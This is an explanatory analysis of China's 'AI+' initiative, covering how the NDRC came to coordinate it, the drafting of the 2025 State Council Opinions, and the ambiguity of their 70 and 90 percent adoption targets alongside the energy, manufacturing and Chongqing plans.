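# The NDRC and China's AI+ initiative, 2024 to 2025

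## How the NDRC came to lead on AI, and the first AI+ announcement, to the end of 2024

The AI+ initiative (人工智能+行动, also translated as "AI Plus") is the Chinese government's programme for spreading artificial intelligence through the economy, public services and government. Premier Li Qiang announced it in March 2024, in a single clause of a long speech. Seventeen months later the State Council, China's cabinet, set goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035 in *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), better known as the 2025 Opinions. It also put the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's economic planning agency, in charge of overall coordination. Science officials and then internet regulators had led Chinese AI policy for most of the preceding eight years, so choosing an economic planner was a change.

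### A planning agency among ministries

The NDRC is one of the ministries and commissions that make up the State Council. It formally has the same rank as the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees manufacturing, software and telecoms, so it cannot simply give them orders. Its influence comes from drafting the five-year plans and from reporting to the national legislature each March on the past year's economic plan and the coming year's. Few other agencies have such a regular reason to involve themselves in other ministries' work. The 2024 report, for example, covers subjects from grain yields to nuclear fusion.

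The plan report goes to the legislature alongside the better-known Government Work Report, the premier's annual statement of results and plans. Neither is a law, and the Work Report gets its force from what officials do next. On 12 March 2024, just after that year's session closed, Li chaired a cabinet meeting that adopted a plan dividing the year's key work among departments. According to *李强主持召开国务院常务会议* (2024), from the official news agency Xinhua, lead departments were to coordinate each task, supporting departments were to cooperate, and inspections would follow. A department can therefore be assigned a task from the premier's speech within about a week.

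State Council "opinions" also work through the chain of command. The State Council addressed the 2025 Opinions to every provincial government and all its ministries, and told them to adapt the policy to local conditions. The document sets no penalties for failure and commits no specific sum of money. *'AI +' Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation* (Hope, 2025) points out that central documents of this type often function as signals, which lower levels of government turn into their own plans. Much therefore depends on the coordinating body.

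### Three lead agencies in seven years

*China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, by Singer and Sheehan (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment, gives the fullest account of how the lead on AI passed between agencies. They argue that Chinese AI policy swings between growth and control, and that each swing has brought a different agency to prominence. In their account, leaders favour growth when they feel technologically behind and tighten control when they feel strong.

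In 2017 the State Council published the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a global leader in AI by 2030. The Ministry of Science and Technology coordinated the plan, setting up advisory committees and steering money towards research and applications. The government regulated AI very little. Leaders thought of AI as a set of separate tools, such as face recognition and industrial automation, and treated it much as they had treated 5G.

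In early 2020 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, took the lead on AI policy. Chinese firms by then dominated the world market for facial recognition, and the economy rebounded to 8.4 percent growth in 2021, so strict rules looked unlikely to do much economic damage. They also looked necessary to the Communist Party, because recommendation algorithms determined what hundreds of millions of people read and watched each day. The CAC's rules on those algorithms took effect in March 2022, and its rules on deepfakes followed in January 2023.

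ChatGPT's release in November 2022 upset both conditions that had favoured the CAC. It showed that Chinese developers were behind. Growth for 2022 was 3.1 percent, youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, and new American export controls threatened the supply of advanced chips. The CAC did not change its approach at first. Its draft rules on generative AI, published in April 2023, demanded "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, a standard no developer could meet. Scholars objected in print and at roundtables, companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly, and the final version that July was noticeably softer.

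Singer and Sheehan see the NDRC rising at this point, and they offer two pieces of evidence. The NDRC was the second of seven bodies to sign the final generative AI rules, after the CAC. Signature order matters in the Chinese system, they explain, because it affects budgets and careers. They also point to the NDRC's efforts to establish the macro-policy orientation consistency evaluation, which requires officials to check a new rule's economic effects, including its effect on business confidence, before it takes effect.

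The evidence is suggestive but fairly thin. The CAC still signed the regulation on chatbot output first. The NDRC signed second, which suggests that the leadership wanted economic planners involved, but not that it had put them in charge of AI. The evaluations cover policy of every kind, and their scope was expanding. In March 2024 Li told departments to include non-economic policies, and the NDRC promised strict requirements and proper procedures. This gave economic planners grounds to question a content regulator's draft, but only over its cost to the economy. Singer and Sheehan are cautious too. They list the CAC and the NDRC jointly as the key agencies for late 2022 to early 2025, and put "TBD" for the period after that. Their paper came out in July 2025, about five weeks before the State Council settled the matter.

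### The name and its model

AI+ followed two earlier "plus" initiatives. The government proposed "Internet+" in its 2015 Government Work Report and "Smart+" in the 2019 report (Xu and Castro, 2024, *What's Next After the Two Sessions for AI in China*). Each time, it named a technology and invited every traditional sector to adopt it.

Internet+ is the most important precedent for AI+ because many in Beijing regard it as a success. *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025) describes the approach, in which the central government clearly signals demand, and local governments and private investors supply most of the money and ideas. Many projects fail, some succeed, and the economy grows. Much of the funding system already existed. By Singer and Sheehan's figures, the state created an average of 238 government venture funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and these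 funds brought investment to inland regions that private capital had neglected. Singer and Sheehan call AI+ a spin-off of Internet+ and, as it stood in mid-2025, a "policy meme", meaning a rallying cry that helps officials and companies gather resources for a shared goal, without a plan that assigns duties to particular ministries.

The label "AI+" had been in use for years. Hope traces it back at least to a three-year action plan for AI issued in 2016 under the Internet+ banner. Hope attributes that plan to the NDRC, which suggests that the commission was interested in AI before the science ministry took the lead, and that its later rise was partly a return to an earlier role. The 2017 national plan did not use the phrase, but within weeks of its release the press was writing about "AI+Education", and by 2018 there were "AI+" traffic lights.

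Local governments then took up the "AI+" label. A pilot zone launched in Shanghai in 2019 paired AI with manufacturing, transport and daily life, and in January 2020 Beijing's municipal government announced plans for "AI+health" and an "AI+government affairs" platform. A Beijing plan of May 2023 reversed the formula, calling for "X+AI" training that would combine AI with other disciplines. Hope sees this history as a good example of how China makes policy, with almost a decade of local experiment before the central government commits itself. That may be so, but Hope mostly documents the spread of a phrase, which does not show whether anyone in the central government studied how the Shanghai or Beijing schemes had performed before adopting the name.

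### March 2024

Just before the legislature met, NDRC chairman Zheng Shanjie toured AI organisations in Beijing. *China's 'two sessions' 2024* (William Zheng, 2024) reported that he visited the search company Baidu, the AI firms 4Paradigm, Baichuan and Zhipu, and the Zhiyuan research institute. The chairman urged them to strengthen research, expand industrial applications and "accelerate the high-quality development" of the industry. The NDRC gave no further details. The tour shows that AI had the chairman's attention that week, but it does not prove that the NDRC wrote the AI+ clause.

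Li delivered the State Council's *Report on the Work of the Government* (2024) on 5 March. In its only sentence on AI+, the government promises to expand research on big data and AI and the use of both, to "launch an AI Plus initiative" (in the official English version), and to create internationally competitive clusters of digital industry. The sentence is in a passage on the digital economy, between promises to merge digital technology with the real economy and to digitalise manufacturing. Xu and Castro wrote soon afterwards that the content of the initiative was an open question.

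The NDRC's plan report went to the same session, and the legislature approved it on 11 March, according to Xinhua's *Report on China's national economic, social development plan* (2024). In the English copy hosted by the newsletter Pekingnology, the NDRC says it will carry out AI+ "to empower key areas in an orderly way" and to reshape industries faster. This is only slightly more informative than the premier's version. The NDRC placed AI+ under emerging and future industries, alongside quantum technology, hydrogen and nuclear fusion, and used a different slogan, "Data ×", in its section on digital technology. The two reports therefore put AI+ under different headings, and neither passage on AI+ named an agency to run it.

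Other ministries soon spoke publicly for AI+. On 24 March, at a forum in Beijing, vice minister of science and technology Wu Zhaohui described it as a way to get AI into use through large demonstration projects, according to the China Development Research Foundation's record of the session, *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024). Two days later, MIIT spokesman Zhao Zhiguo told a press conference that the initiative would begin during 2024 and that large language models would lead it, Global Times reported in *China to accelerate AI innovation to empower high-tech manufacturing* (2024). Each official described AI+ in terms of his own ministry's work. Even if the NDRC was already the lead agency that spring, the other ministries acted as though that role was still open.

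Accounts differ on when the AI+ initiative began. Singer dates the launch to the Central Economic Work Conference of December 2024, the annual meeting at which the leadership sets economic priorities for the coming year, as does the paper with Sheehan. But the documents point to an earlier first announcement. Xinhua's one-line notice, *China to launch AI Plus initiative*, is dated 5 March 2024, and a French Treasury note on economic policy also traces the initiative to that year's legislative session. Kong and Li (2026), in *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”*, give the 2024 Government Work Report as its origin.

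The later date is understandable, because some reports on the Central Economic Work Conference in December 2024 presented AI+ as new. China Daily's *China holds Central Economic Work Conference to make plans for 2025* (2024) repeated the words "launch an AI Plus initiative", and the state broadcaster CGTN (2024) listed "AI+" among the new phrases in the conference's science and technology task. Jia, in *Full text & Analysis of the Central Economic Work Conference*, counted it among seven action plans and special initiatives, the most on record. But AI+ was first announced in March 2024, and in December it joined the leadership's short list for 2025. The repeated promise to "launch" it suggests that little had happened at national level in the meantime.

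### New quality productive forces

Both the March report and the December conference linked AI+ to a broader slogan, "new quality productive forces" (新质生产力). "Productive forces" is Marx's term for the labour, tools and knowledge a society uses to produce things. Xi Jinping introduced the longer phrase in 2023, in September according to the law firm Zhong Lun's article *“AI+” Initiative*. Global Times' *China’s New Quality Productive Forces Speed up Industrial Upgrading, Transformation* (2024) defines it as advanced productivity "freed from the traditional economic growth mode" and marked by high technology, high efficiency and high quality.

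That could mean almost anything, but the slogan does have an economic core. In the 2024 Work Report it heads the first of the year's major tasks, and the text underneath calls for raising total factor productivity. Economists use this term for the part of output that the quantity of capital and labour does not explain. In the standard textbook form,

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, α is capital's share of income and A is total factor productivity. The growth of A is what remains after subtracting the contributions of the other two:

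growth of A = growth of Y − α × growth of K − (1 − α) × growth of L

If output grows by 5 percent, capital grows by 6 percent, the workforce stays the same size, and α is one half, then capital accounts for three percentage points of the growth and productivity for the other two. A country that has relied on heavy investment and whose workforce is no longer growing needs productivity to contribute more, and this is the different way of growing that the slogan describes.

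The case for AI as a means to this end rests on its wide range of uses. Kong and Li describe official policy as treating AI as a general-purpose technology that, like electricity, can change how work gets done in nearly every sector. A Chinese academic article from 2024, *“Artificial Intelligence +” Empowers the Development of New Quality Productive Forces*, argues that AI makes production more efficient, lowers its cost and creates new kinds of value, which upgrades old industries and stimulates new ones. On this argument, the gains depend on how widely firms use AI, so a programme to promote adoption matters at least as much as one to build better models. The article also acknowledges obstacles, including dependence on foreign core technologies, uneven regional development and a lack of strong supporting policies for AI+.

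In the growth equation, servers and data centres count as capital. If a factory buys AI equipment and earns only what it would have earned from any other machine, output rises but A, total factor productivity, does not. AI raises A only where the added output exceeds what the added spending would normally bring, which is hard to know in advance. The government did not commit to a figure. Total factor productivity is not among the nine main targets for the year in Li's 2024 report, which range from GDP growth to grain output.

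The 2024 report used the slogan "new quality productive forces" as a heading and mentioned AI+ in a clause several paragraphs below it. The Opinions of August 2025 are entirely about AI+, and their overall requirements list new quality productive forces as one of several things the initiative should help bring about, along with new infrastructure and new jobs. The numerical goals are for adoption, at more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, so an official can meet them without showing any gain in productivity.

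In principle, the slogan rules out funding more of the old investment-led growth, but it excludes very little within high technology. A mayor choosing between a drone park and a hospital AI system could use it to justify either one. In 2024, officials applied it to AI, biomanufacturing, commercial spaceflight, new materials, quantum technology and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and air taxis.

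The Henan Provincial Government's *河南省推动“人工智能+”行动计划* (2024), an AI+ plan issued that October, uses the slogan "new quality productive forces" to justify the programme in its opening statement of purpose. It then lists other criteria for choosing fields: good existing data, a strong demonstration effect, high practical value and the potential to spread. The plan also sets targets for the end of 2026, including more than 20 industry-specific models and about 100 model cases. This is only one province's plan, and it may not represent the rest of the country.

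Xi came closer to giving a criterion. On 5 March 2024, the day of Li's report, he told delegates from Jiangsu province to develop new quality productive forces according to local conditions (Nanjing Audit University study pack, *南审党外人士学习材料*, 2024). Li likewise warned in his report against overcapacity and "poor-quality, redundant development". A local official who took both instructions seriously would have grounds to turn down a fashionable project that did not suit the area. But the instructions do not specify which projects are suitable, and provincial officials eager to show enthusiasm for AI can usually find some local condition to justify one.

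## Drafting and presenting the State Council policy, January to August 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a powerful and inexpensive reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. By early March organisations in education, healthcare and the justice system had built R1 into their services, according to *Guardrails needed for AI growth* (Cao, 2025). On 4 March Lou Qinjian, spokesman for the legislature's annual session, cited DeepSeek as evidence that an open and sharing approach to innovation was right.

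Li Qiang announced the AI+ initiative ten months before DeepSeek released R1, so DeepSeek cannot explain why the initiative exists, but it may explain why the government became more willing to back AI companies. In the September 2025 essay *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan writes that the internet regulator, the CAC, largely blocked the wide release of large language models for the first eight months of 2023 and began to streamline its procedures only in 2024. Sheehan dates the government's full embrace of AI companies to the DeepSeek moment.

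### The March reports

Li's Government Work Report of 5 March 2025 set out plans for AI+, which a year earlier he had promised only to launch. According to the summary in gov.cn's *Chinese robots show skills* (2025), the government would use AI+ to combine digital technology with China's strengths in manufacturing and market size. It would also support the wide use of large models and develop connected new-energy vehicles, AI phones and computers, and intelligent robots. In August, the 2025 Opinions repeated almost all of this product list and added smart home devices and wearables.

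Chen Changsheng explained the passage to the press. He was deputy director of the State Council Research Office and deputy head of the group that drafted the Work Report, according to policycn's *government work report reaffirms AI+ initiative*. Some of the August policy therefore first appeared in a text that the premier's drafting group prepared, though the NDRC may have contributed to it.

The NDRC submitted its annual plan report to the legislature on the same day, and the legislature approved it on 11 March. In its summary, the NDRC reported that the government had set aside 300 billion yuan in 2024 for two schemes, one to help firms replace old equipment and the other to help households trade in old goods for new ones. In August 2025 the NDRC named both schemes among the sources of money for AI.

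### Approval and publication

Li chaired the State Council meeting that approved the AI+ policy on 31 July, according to Trivium China's *State Council approves “AI Plus” initiative to boost industry adoption* (2025). The meeting called for large-scale commercial use of AI, and told government departments and state-owned enterprises to lead by opening their own operations to AI suppliers. It also asked for more computing power and data, and for "dynamic, agile" governance of the risks. Most of these instructions, which SESEC's *China Approves “AI +” Action Plan to Drive Industrial Integration* (2025) lists, have close counterparts in the final text, so much of the policy was probably settled by then. The exception is the instruction to government departments and state-owned enterprises, which the Opinions do not repeat. (SESEC is a European project that follows Chinese technical standards.)

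On 1 August, the day after the meeting, the NDRC said in a statement that AI had entered a "critical stage of implementation" and promised to curb disorderly competition between businesses (investingLive, 2025). The State Council dated the finished Opinions 21 August and published them on 26 August.

### Who wrote it

Sheehan calls the NDRC "the actual author" of the plan, which the State Council then released. This is the most direct statement by a specialist on who wrote the plan, but Sheehan gives no source for it. In the same essay, Sheehan says the NDRC had been in charge of guiding AI policy across the bureaucracy for the previous two years. Sheehan's July paper with Singer had left open which agency was currently in the lead. The publication of the Opinions may have convinced Sheehan that it was the NDRC, in which case the claim about authorship is partly an inference from the NDRC's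 role as coordinator.

The NDRC's conduct on publication day also suggests that it prepared the policy. One of its officials answered reporters' questions about it in detail, as the ministry that prepares a State Council document in China often does. However, an agency that has to run a programme would also have good reason to explain it. The NDRC's high-tech department also posted a long commentary that day by Zhou Min, deputy director of the State Information Center, a research body under the NDRC. *Reflections on 石英, 智能社会”研究三题* (Backer, 2025) reproduces the commentary in full.

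Zhou's commentary goes through the policy part by part, so people around the NDRC must have had the text before the public did. Zhou says the Opinions build on three Chinese advantages, a complete industrial system, a huge market and plentiful uses for AI, which is the list from the July meeting. The published Opinions and the NDRC official's interview list abundant data instead of the huge market. Zhou may have been working from an earlier version or from the meeting's announcement, and could have had either without being on the drafting team, which makes the commentary weaker evidence of authorship.

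The policy also includes a sentence on jobs. Sheehan had heard rumours that the NDRC was increasingly worried about unemployment caused by AI and had commissioned a major study of it. The Opinions are the highest-level Chinese document in which Sheehan has seen the risk addressed directly. The NDRC, as an economic planner, would be a natural source for the sentence, but so would a labour ministry.

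The NDRC therefore probably led the drafting, though it may not have been the sole author. The policy covers schools, hospitals, policing, farming, public procurement and diplomacy, and other ministries would normally expect a say on their own fields. There is no public record of which ministries commented or what they changed. The Opinions carry only the State Council's name, and neither they nor the NDRC's interview identifies a drafting team, mentions a public draft or names a company that officials consulted. By contrast, the CAC published a draft of its rules on generative AI, so outsiders could compare it with the final version.

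The NDRC's coordinating role is much better documented. In the last part of the Opinions, the State Council tells the NDRC to "strengthen overall coordination" and to get the various parties working together. That part does not name any other ministry, divide the tasks among departments, set up a joint committee or require anyone to report to the NDRC. The NDRC therefore received responsibility for the whole programme without any stated power over the ministries that would carry out most of it.

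### The NDRC's explanation of 26 August

Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy* translates the NDRC official's interview in full. Asked about the policy's background, the official argued that this was a "critical window" for putting AI to use, because the technology was moving from experiment to practical value. The official said that early market tests had shown AI could solve complicated real problems, that demand was stronger than ever, and that smart devices, robots and intelligent agents (software that carries out multi-step tasks) were already entering factories and homes.

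The official's second reason was that "the certainty of AI applications" would offset uncertainty in the technology and in the external environment. The official did not say what the external uncertainty was, but American controls on advanced chips are the obvious candidate. By this reasoning, a country that cannot be sure of leading in the best models can still benefit from using good ones. The argument works only if those benefits are certain, and the official gave no figures for them.

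In the interview, the official also said that people had an uneven understanding of what AI could do. Economic Information Daily's *Six Priorities and Eight Foundational Support Capabilities Highlighted* (2025) words this as "divergent views on the role of AI". The official added that suppliers and users were poorly matched, and that projects stalled at the "last mile" between a working model and daily use. The official presented the policy as a response to companies' concerns and said it was also meant to address too much emphasis on hardware, fragmented applications and little open-source activity.

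The policy supposedly stood out because it gave the market a clear direction, built confidence, brought tangible benefits to groups from researchers to consumers, and was practical. The first three features could describe almost any Chinese industrial policy. The claim to be practical is easier to check, because it rests on the three problems. The Opinions are specific on open source, where they propose that universities count contributions to projects towards students' credits and teachers' records. For fragmented applications, they propose common standards and national pilot bases. They are less convincing on hardware, because although they devote sections to models, data and software services, they also back "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters.

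The official devoted one full answer to the pilot bases, shared facilities where firms in one industry can test AI applications before wide use. The first fields include manufacturing, healthcare, transport, finance and energy. A single hospital or parts maker may lack the data and computing power to test a system properly. A base would provide both in standardised form, along with models, and bring suppliers and users together, so that firms do not each have to pay to solve the same problem.

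Next, the NDRC would work with other departments to identify high-value uses of AI, judging them by potential, maturity and impact, and introduce them in phases. Government bodies and state-owned enterprises would open their operations to AI, as requested at the July meeting. The NDRC would also keep assessing AI's effect on industry and employment. The Opinions' sentence on jobs is ambiguous, and one English version renders it as using AI to assess employment risks, while another renders it as assessing the employment risks of AI. The interview's reference to assessing AI's effect on employment supports the second reading.

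### The press conference of 29 August

Three days later, three officials spoke at an NDRC press conference on the economy. Zhang Kailin, deputy director of the NDRC's department of innovation and high-tech development, explained how the policy would be carried out. SESEC lists the three lines of work he described.

The first was supporting policy. The NDRC would prepare plans for key industries under each of the six areas in the Opinions, issue guidance on matters such as safety governance, and speed up the writing of technical standards. The second was major projects, which included pilot bases, joint research on strategically important uses, new kinds of subsidy for AI consumer products, and more "AI vouchers". These vouchers, funded by government bonds, lower what firms pay for computing power. The third was demonstration. Leading companies and research institutes would form teams to find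 valuable uses and produce model cases, while local governments would try new ways to match suppliers with users and reward results.

Vouchers fit the complaint about hardware better than construction subsidies would, since vouchers pay for using computers. But not everyone agreed that China had enough computers. *AI set for greater policy support* (Tan and Ouyang, 2025) quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, as saying that computing power still fell short of market demand. Both views could be right if the existing capacity is in the wrong place or of the wrong kind, and vouchers can do little about either problem.

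Zhang also promised more investment in major AI projects. According to Tan and Ouyang, he said the money would come from the equipment-renewal and trade-in schemes, the central government's investment budget and local governments' special bonds. All of these already existed, and he gave no total. Local governments have to repay their special bonds, so part of the promised support would come from the authorities expected to act on the policy.

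Huo Fupeng, director of the NDRC's innovation-driven development centre, called the next one to two years a "critical window" for AI deployment and urged the mobilisation of resources across society, according to Xinhua's *China aims for AI application breakthroughs in key sectors* (2025). The official interviewed on 26 August had used the same phrase without specifying a period. Huo's window ends around 2027, the first deadline in the Opinions, which leaves little time for the slow institutional work of standards and data sharing.

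Huo also addressed consumption, expecting AI to improve services such as entertainment, online shopping, elderly care and childcare, and smart devices to create new demand. The NDRC had reason to stress this because weak household spending was among the main problems it faced that year. But the new demand might not raise total spending, since a household that buys an AI phone may put off buying something else. Total spending rises only if the new products raise people's incomes or lead them to save less.

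Li Chao, the NDRC's spokeswoman, spoke about the wider economy, including the "unified national market", a long-running effort to let goods, capital and companies move between provinces under the same rules. Zhu reports in *China's Top Planning Agency Issues Roadmap* that she promised to publish an action plan for this market, remove market barriers, speed up the revision of the Price Law and act against selling below cost. She also said that the NDRC would regulate how local governments attract investment. None of this was specifically about AI, but it could affect AI+ a good deal, because a city that wants an AI industry usually starts by offering companies favourable terms to move there.

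### Acting without copying

Zhang's most widely reported remark was a warning, which Fortune (2025) quotes as "We will resolutely avoid disorderly competition or a 'follow-the-crowd' approach." He said provinces should develop AI according to their own advantages, resources and industrial base, and complement one another. Xi Jinping had similarly cautioned in July against excessive local investment in AI. Fortune links both statements to electric vehicles and other new industries, where overcapacity had helped push prices down.

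The same policy required every province to act, and many already had. Beijing's plan for 2024 and 2025, which lists the Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform as its first author, covers robotics, education, healthcare and other fields. In April 2025 Guangdong's provincial office for AI and robotics issued a first list of 30 types of AI use in manufacturing, education, healthcare and safety. The NDRC was therefore trying to coordinate a movement that, at least in its 2025 form, had started without it.

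Local officials find the two instructions hard to combine. Inaction is easy to see and looks like disobedience to the centre, while duplication is noticed only when someone compares many provinces' plans, and by then the money may have been spent. The Opinions add to the difficulty by telling officials to spread best practices, which means copying what has worked elsewhere.

Distinguishing the use of AI from its production resolves much of the conflict. A diffusion policy is meant to encourage copying, such as a hospital in Henan adopting a diagnostic tool that works in Beijing. But if twenty provinces each build a data centre and subsidise a robot maker, they may create more capacity than anyone can use. Zhang's warning makes good sense for production projects like these and very little for adoption. He did not draw this distinction in his reported remarks, and Fortune noted that the NDRC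 had not specified which part of the sector needed restraint.

The NDRC has some means of enforcing the warning. It manages the central investment budget, so it can refuse to fund a project that duplicates another, and it can choose where to put the national pilot bases. It has less control over cities that spend their own money. The criteria it announced on 26 August (potential, maturity and impact) help officials decide whether an application is worthwhile, but they don't cover how many neighbouring cities are planning the same thing, which officials also need to know.

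## The adoption targets, national and by sector, August 2025 to 2026

The State Council's 2025 Opinions named six areas for applying AI but set only two numerical targets. The penetration rate of new-generation smart terminals, intelligent agents and similar applications should exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. A penetration rate is the share of a group that uses a technology, and smart terminals are AI-equipped devices such as connected cars, phones and home appliances. The Opinions set no separate targets for the six areas, and the targets for particular industries come from plans that ministries issued later.

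### Six areas and eight supports

In science and technology, the State Council wants researchers to build large models for scientific work, share high-quality datasets, and combine AI with fields such as biomanufacturing and 6G. It also asks philosophers and social scientists to study how AI affects human judgement. In industry, it wants companies to use AI at every stage from design to operation, and farmers to adopt AI-driven breeding, drones and robots. The consumption area covers AI assistants, companionship apps and devices.

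The fourth area, people's livelihoods, includes health assistants for every resident, help with diagnosis, and virtual teachers. AI agents would also fill jobs that are dangerous or short of workers. In governance, officials would use AI for public tendering, disaster warning, policing and pollution monitoring. In global cooperation, China would help developing countries build their own AI capabilities and support the United Nations as the main forum for AI rules.

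The first goal for 2027 is "broad and deep integration" of AI with all six areas. Such integration is much easier to picture in a factory or a hospital than in global cooperation, which is a branch of diplomacy.

The State Council then lists eight supporting capabilities: models, data, computing power, a good environment for developing applications, open source, talent, policy and law, and safety. It wants publicly funded projects to release their copyrighted content lawfully, and it encourages experiments in paying data suppliers according to the value they contribute. It also asks for better rules on tolerating failed trials, which matters to officials who fear blame for a project that doesn't work.

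The remaining goals have no figures. By 2027 the core industries of the "intelligent economy" should be growing rapidly and AI should play a much larger part in public governance. By 2030 the intelligent economy should be a major source of growth. By 2035 China should have fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and society, in support of the existing goal of basically achieving "socialist modernisation" by that year.

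### Seventy percent of what?

The English versions differ on what the percentages cover. The State Council's Chinese text ends its list with 等应用, "and similar applications". Geopolitechs keeps these words in its translation, but gov.cn's English summary and the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology omit them, which makes the target look narrower than it is. If a chatbot on an ordinary phone counts as a similar application, the rate could rise considerably without anyone buying a new device.

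No version identifies the group being measured, and specialists have interpreted the targets differently. Geopolitechs takes the 2027 target to mean that AI assistants, agents and devices will be daily necessities for over 70 percent of people in China, and compares this with the spread of mobile payments between 2015 and 2018. Singer reads the 2030 target as applications across 90 percent of "wide swaths" of the economy, and calls the targets "striking, concrete". Sheehan finds it unclear whether the percentages refer to the six areas or to the whole economy. He asked several people, including Chinese people with legal or policy backgrounds, and got a variety of answers, though most added that the text isn't clear. The United States Studies Centre (USSC), a research institute in Sydney, notes that there is no guidance on how to measure penetration.

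The Opinions partly support each reading. The list of smart terminals appears under consumption and mostly covers things households buy, which favours counting people. But the State Council also wants terminals and agents in finance, law, transport and logistics, where it is more natural to count firms. The 70 percent figure comes directly after the clause on integrating AI with the six areas, so it could reasonably refer to them. The text best supports Sheehan's uncertainty. Singer's word "concrete" fits the dates and percentages but not what they measure.

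The adoption rate can vary greatly depending on what is counted. In an invented example of 100 factories with ten machines each, 80 factories use an agent somewhere, but only 100 of the 1,000 machines run one, so adoption is 80% by factory and 10% by machine.

Rate by factory = 80 ÷ 100 = 80 percent

Rate by machine = 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10 percent

This industry has passed the 2027 target if officials count factories, but it has barely started if they count machines. If they count factories, the cheapest way to raise the rate is to put one agent in each of the 20 that have none. Counting machines would instead give them a reason to extend AI within the 80 factories that already use it, which is probably closer to the "deep" integration that the State Council wants.

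A rate that combines several technologies also depends on whether a person must use one of them or all of them to count. Suppose, in another invented example, that 75 percent of people own an AI phone and 30 percent use an agent. The rate is at least 75 percent if either is enough, but at most 30 percent if both are required. The products also differ greatly in how common they could become. In October 2026 Xinhua listed the terminals in new national opinions on new quality productive forces, which included humanoid robots, connected cars, and AI phones and computers. The same article reported that the robot maker AgiBot had shipped more than 8,600 units in the first half of the year, a tenfold increase. At that scale robots can add almost nothing to a national rate, so nearly all of it would have to come from phones and software.

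Officials would also have to choose whether to count devices in use or devices sold, because AI phones could make up most new phone sales within a year or two while most people still carried older phones. They would need to decide whether owning a device counts as adoption, since many buyers of an AI phone may never use its AI features.

The NDRC had an early chance to settle these questions at a press conference on smart terminals and agents, held just before the October 2025 National Day holiday. According to MLex's *China lays out plan to boost smart terminals, AI agents* (2025), its plan aimed to balance rapid innovation with practical applications and wider participation by industry, but these aims don't specify what to count. Some of the groundwork was still unfinished more than a year later. TMTPost's *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系* (2026) reported that on 3 November 2026 an NDRC official said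 the commission would draw up a guide to classifying AI applications. Such a guide could help officials count applications consistently, though they would still need to choose which group to measure.

### Numbers for energy and manufacturing

The NDRC and the National Energy Administration, which it supervises, issued the first sector plan on 4 September 2025, nine days after the State Council published the Opinions. *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025) has eight parts, from power grids to oil and gas. Under the plan, AI would drive the trucks in open-pit coal mines and adjust the electric current in hydrogen production as the output of wind and solar plants changed.

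Manufacturing took longer. Eight bodies completed a plan on 25 December 2025 and published it on 7 January 2026. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) includes separate guidance for individual industries. Steelmakers, for example, should develop models that predict product performance and trace defects to their source. Both plans set numerical targets for 2027:

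| Target for 2027 | Energy | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | At least 5 specialised models in deep use | 3 to 5 general-purpose models in deep use, plus specialised models for every sector |
| Intelligent agents | No number | 1,000 industrial agents |
| Uses of AI | Ways of applying AI explored for 100 typical uses | 500 typical uses spread across industry |
| Examples for others to follow | At least 10 demonstration projects | 1,000 benchmark enterprises |
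| Datasets | No number | 100 |
| Technical standards | 100 written or improved | No number |
| Leading companies | No number | 2 or 3 with global influence |

Officials can count most of these things, which improves on the national percentages, but the counts are a poor measure of how many companies use AI. MIIT can reach 1,000 benchmark enterprises by choosing 1,000 good factories, including some that adopted AI before the plan existed. An industrial agent counts once toward the target of 1,000 whether it runs in thousands of plants or in a single workshop. The energy target for typical uses is even weaker, because the two agencies promise only to explore ways of applying AI to them.

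Technical standards make it cheaper to connect one company's system to another's, and a successful example may persuade a cautious manager to try AI. Officials can supply both in the hope that adoption follows. Measuring adoption requires surveying companies, and neither the energy plan nor the manufacturing plan had a finished way of doing so. The NDRC and National Energy Administration proposed to "explore" a system of indicators for evaluating AI applications in energy. MIIT said it would establish monitoring and evaluation metrics and assess how mature manufacturers' use of AI was. The maturity assessment could be the more useful of the two, since it might distinguish a factory with one chatbot from one that plans its production with AI.

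The order of the signatures gives some idea of who is in charge. The NDRC signed the energy plan first and addressed it to provincial planning commissions, energy authorities and state-owned companies. MIIT signed the manufacturing plan first, the internet regulator (the CAC) second and the NDRC third. The ministries of education and commerce followed, then the regulators of state-owned enterprises and of markets, and finally the National Data Administration, which is under the NDRC, according to Sheehan. The planners therefore had two signatures, but neither was high enough on the list to suggest that they led the work. The manufacturing plan calls for a mechanism to coordinate departments and doesn't name the NDRC as its head.

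The NDRC therefore coordinates the whole programme but leads the sector plan only in energy, where it already had authority. In manufacturing, which is at least as important to the hoped-for productivity gains, it co-signed another ministry's targets.

### Chongqing moves the dates forward

Local governments had to turn the national percentages into their own plans. Chongqing, a province-level municipality in the south-west, promised a penetration rate above 70 percent by 2026 and above 80 percent by 2027 in its action plan of 13 December 2025, *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025). That would meet the national 2027 target a year early and exceed it by ten points in 2027.

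The city was more precise than the State Council in some respects. It named the departments responsible for each group of tasks. The agriculture commission and the economy and information commission, for example, are jointly responsible for smart farming. The executive vice mayor convenes a coordination group, whose office is in the municipal Development and Reform Commission, the local counterpart of the NDRC. The city also gave state-owned enterprises an incentive to invest in AI. When it assesses their performance, AI spending that qualifies as research expenditure will count as profit, so investing doesn't make a manager's results look worse.

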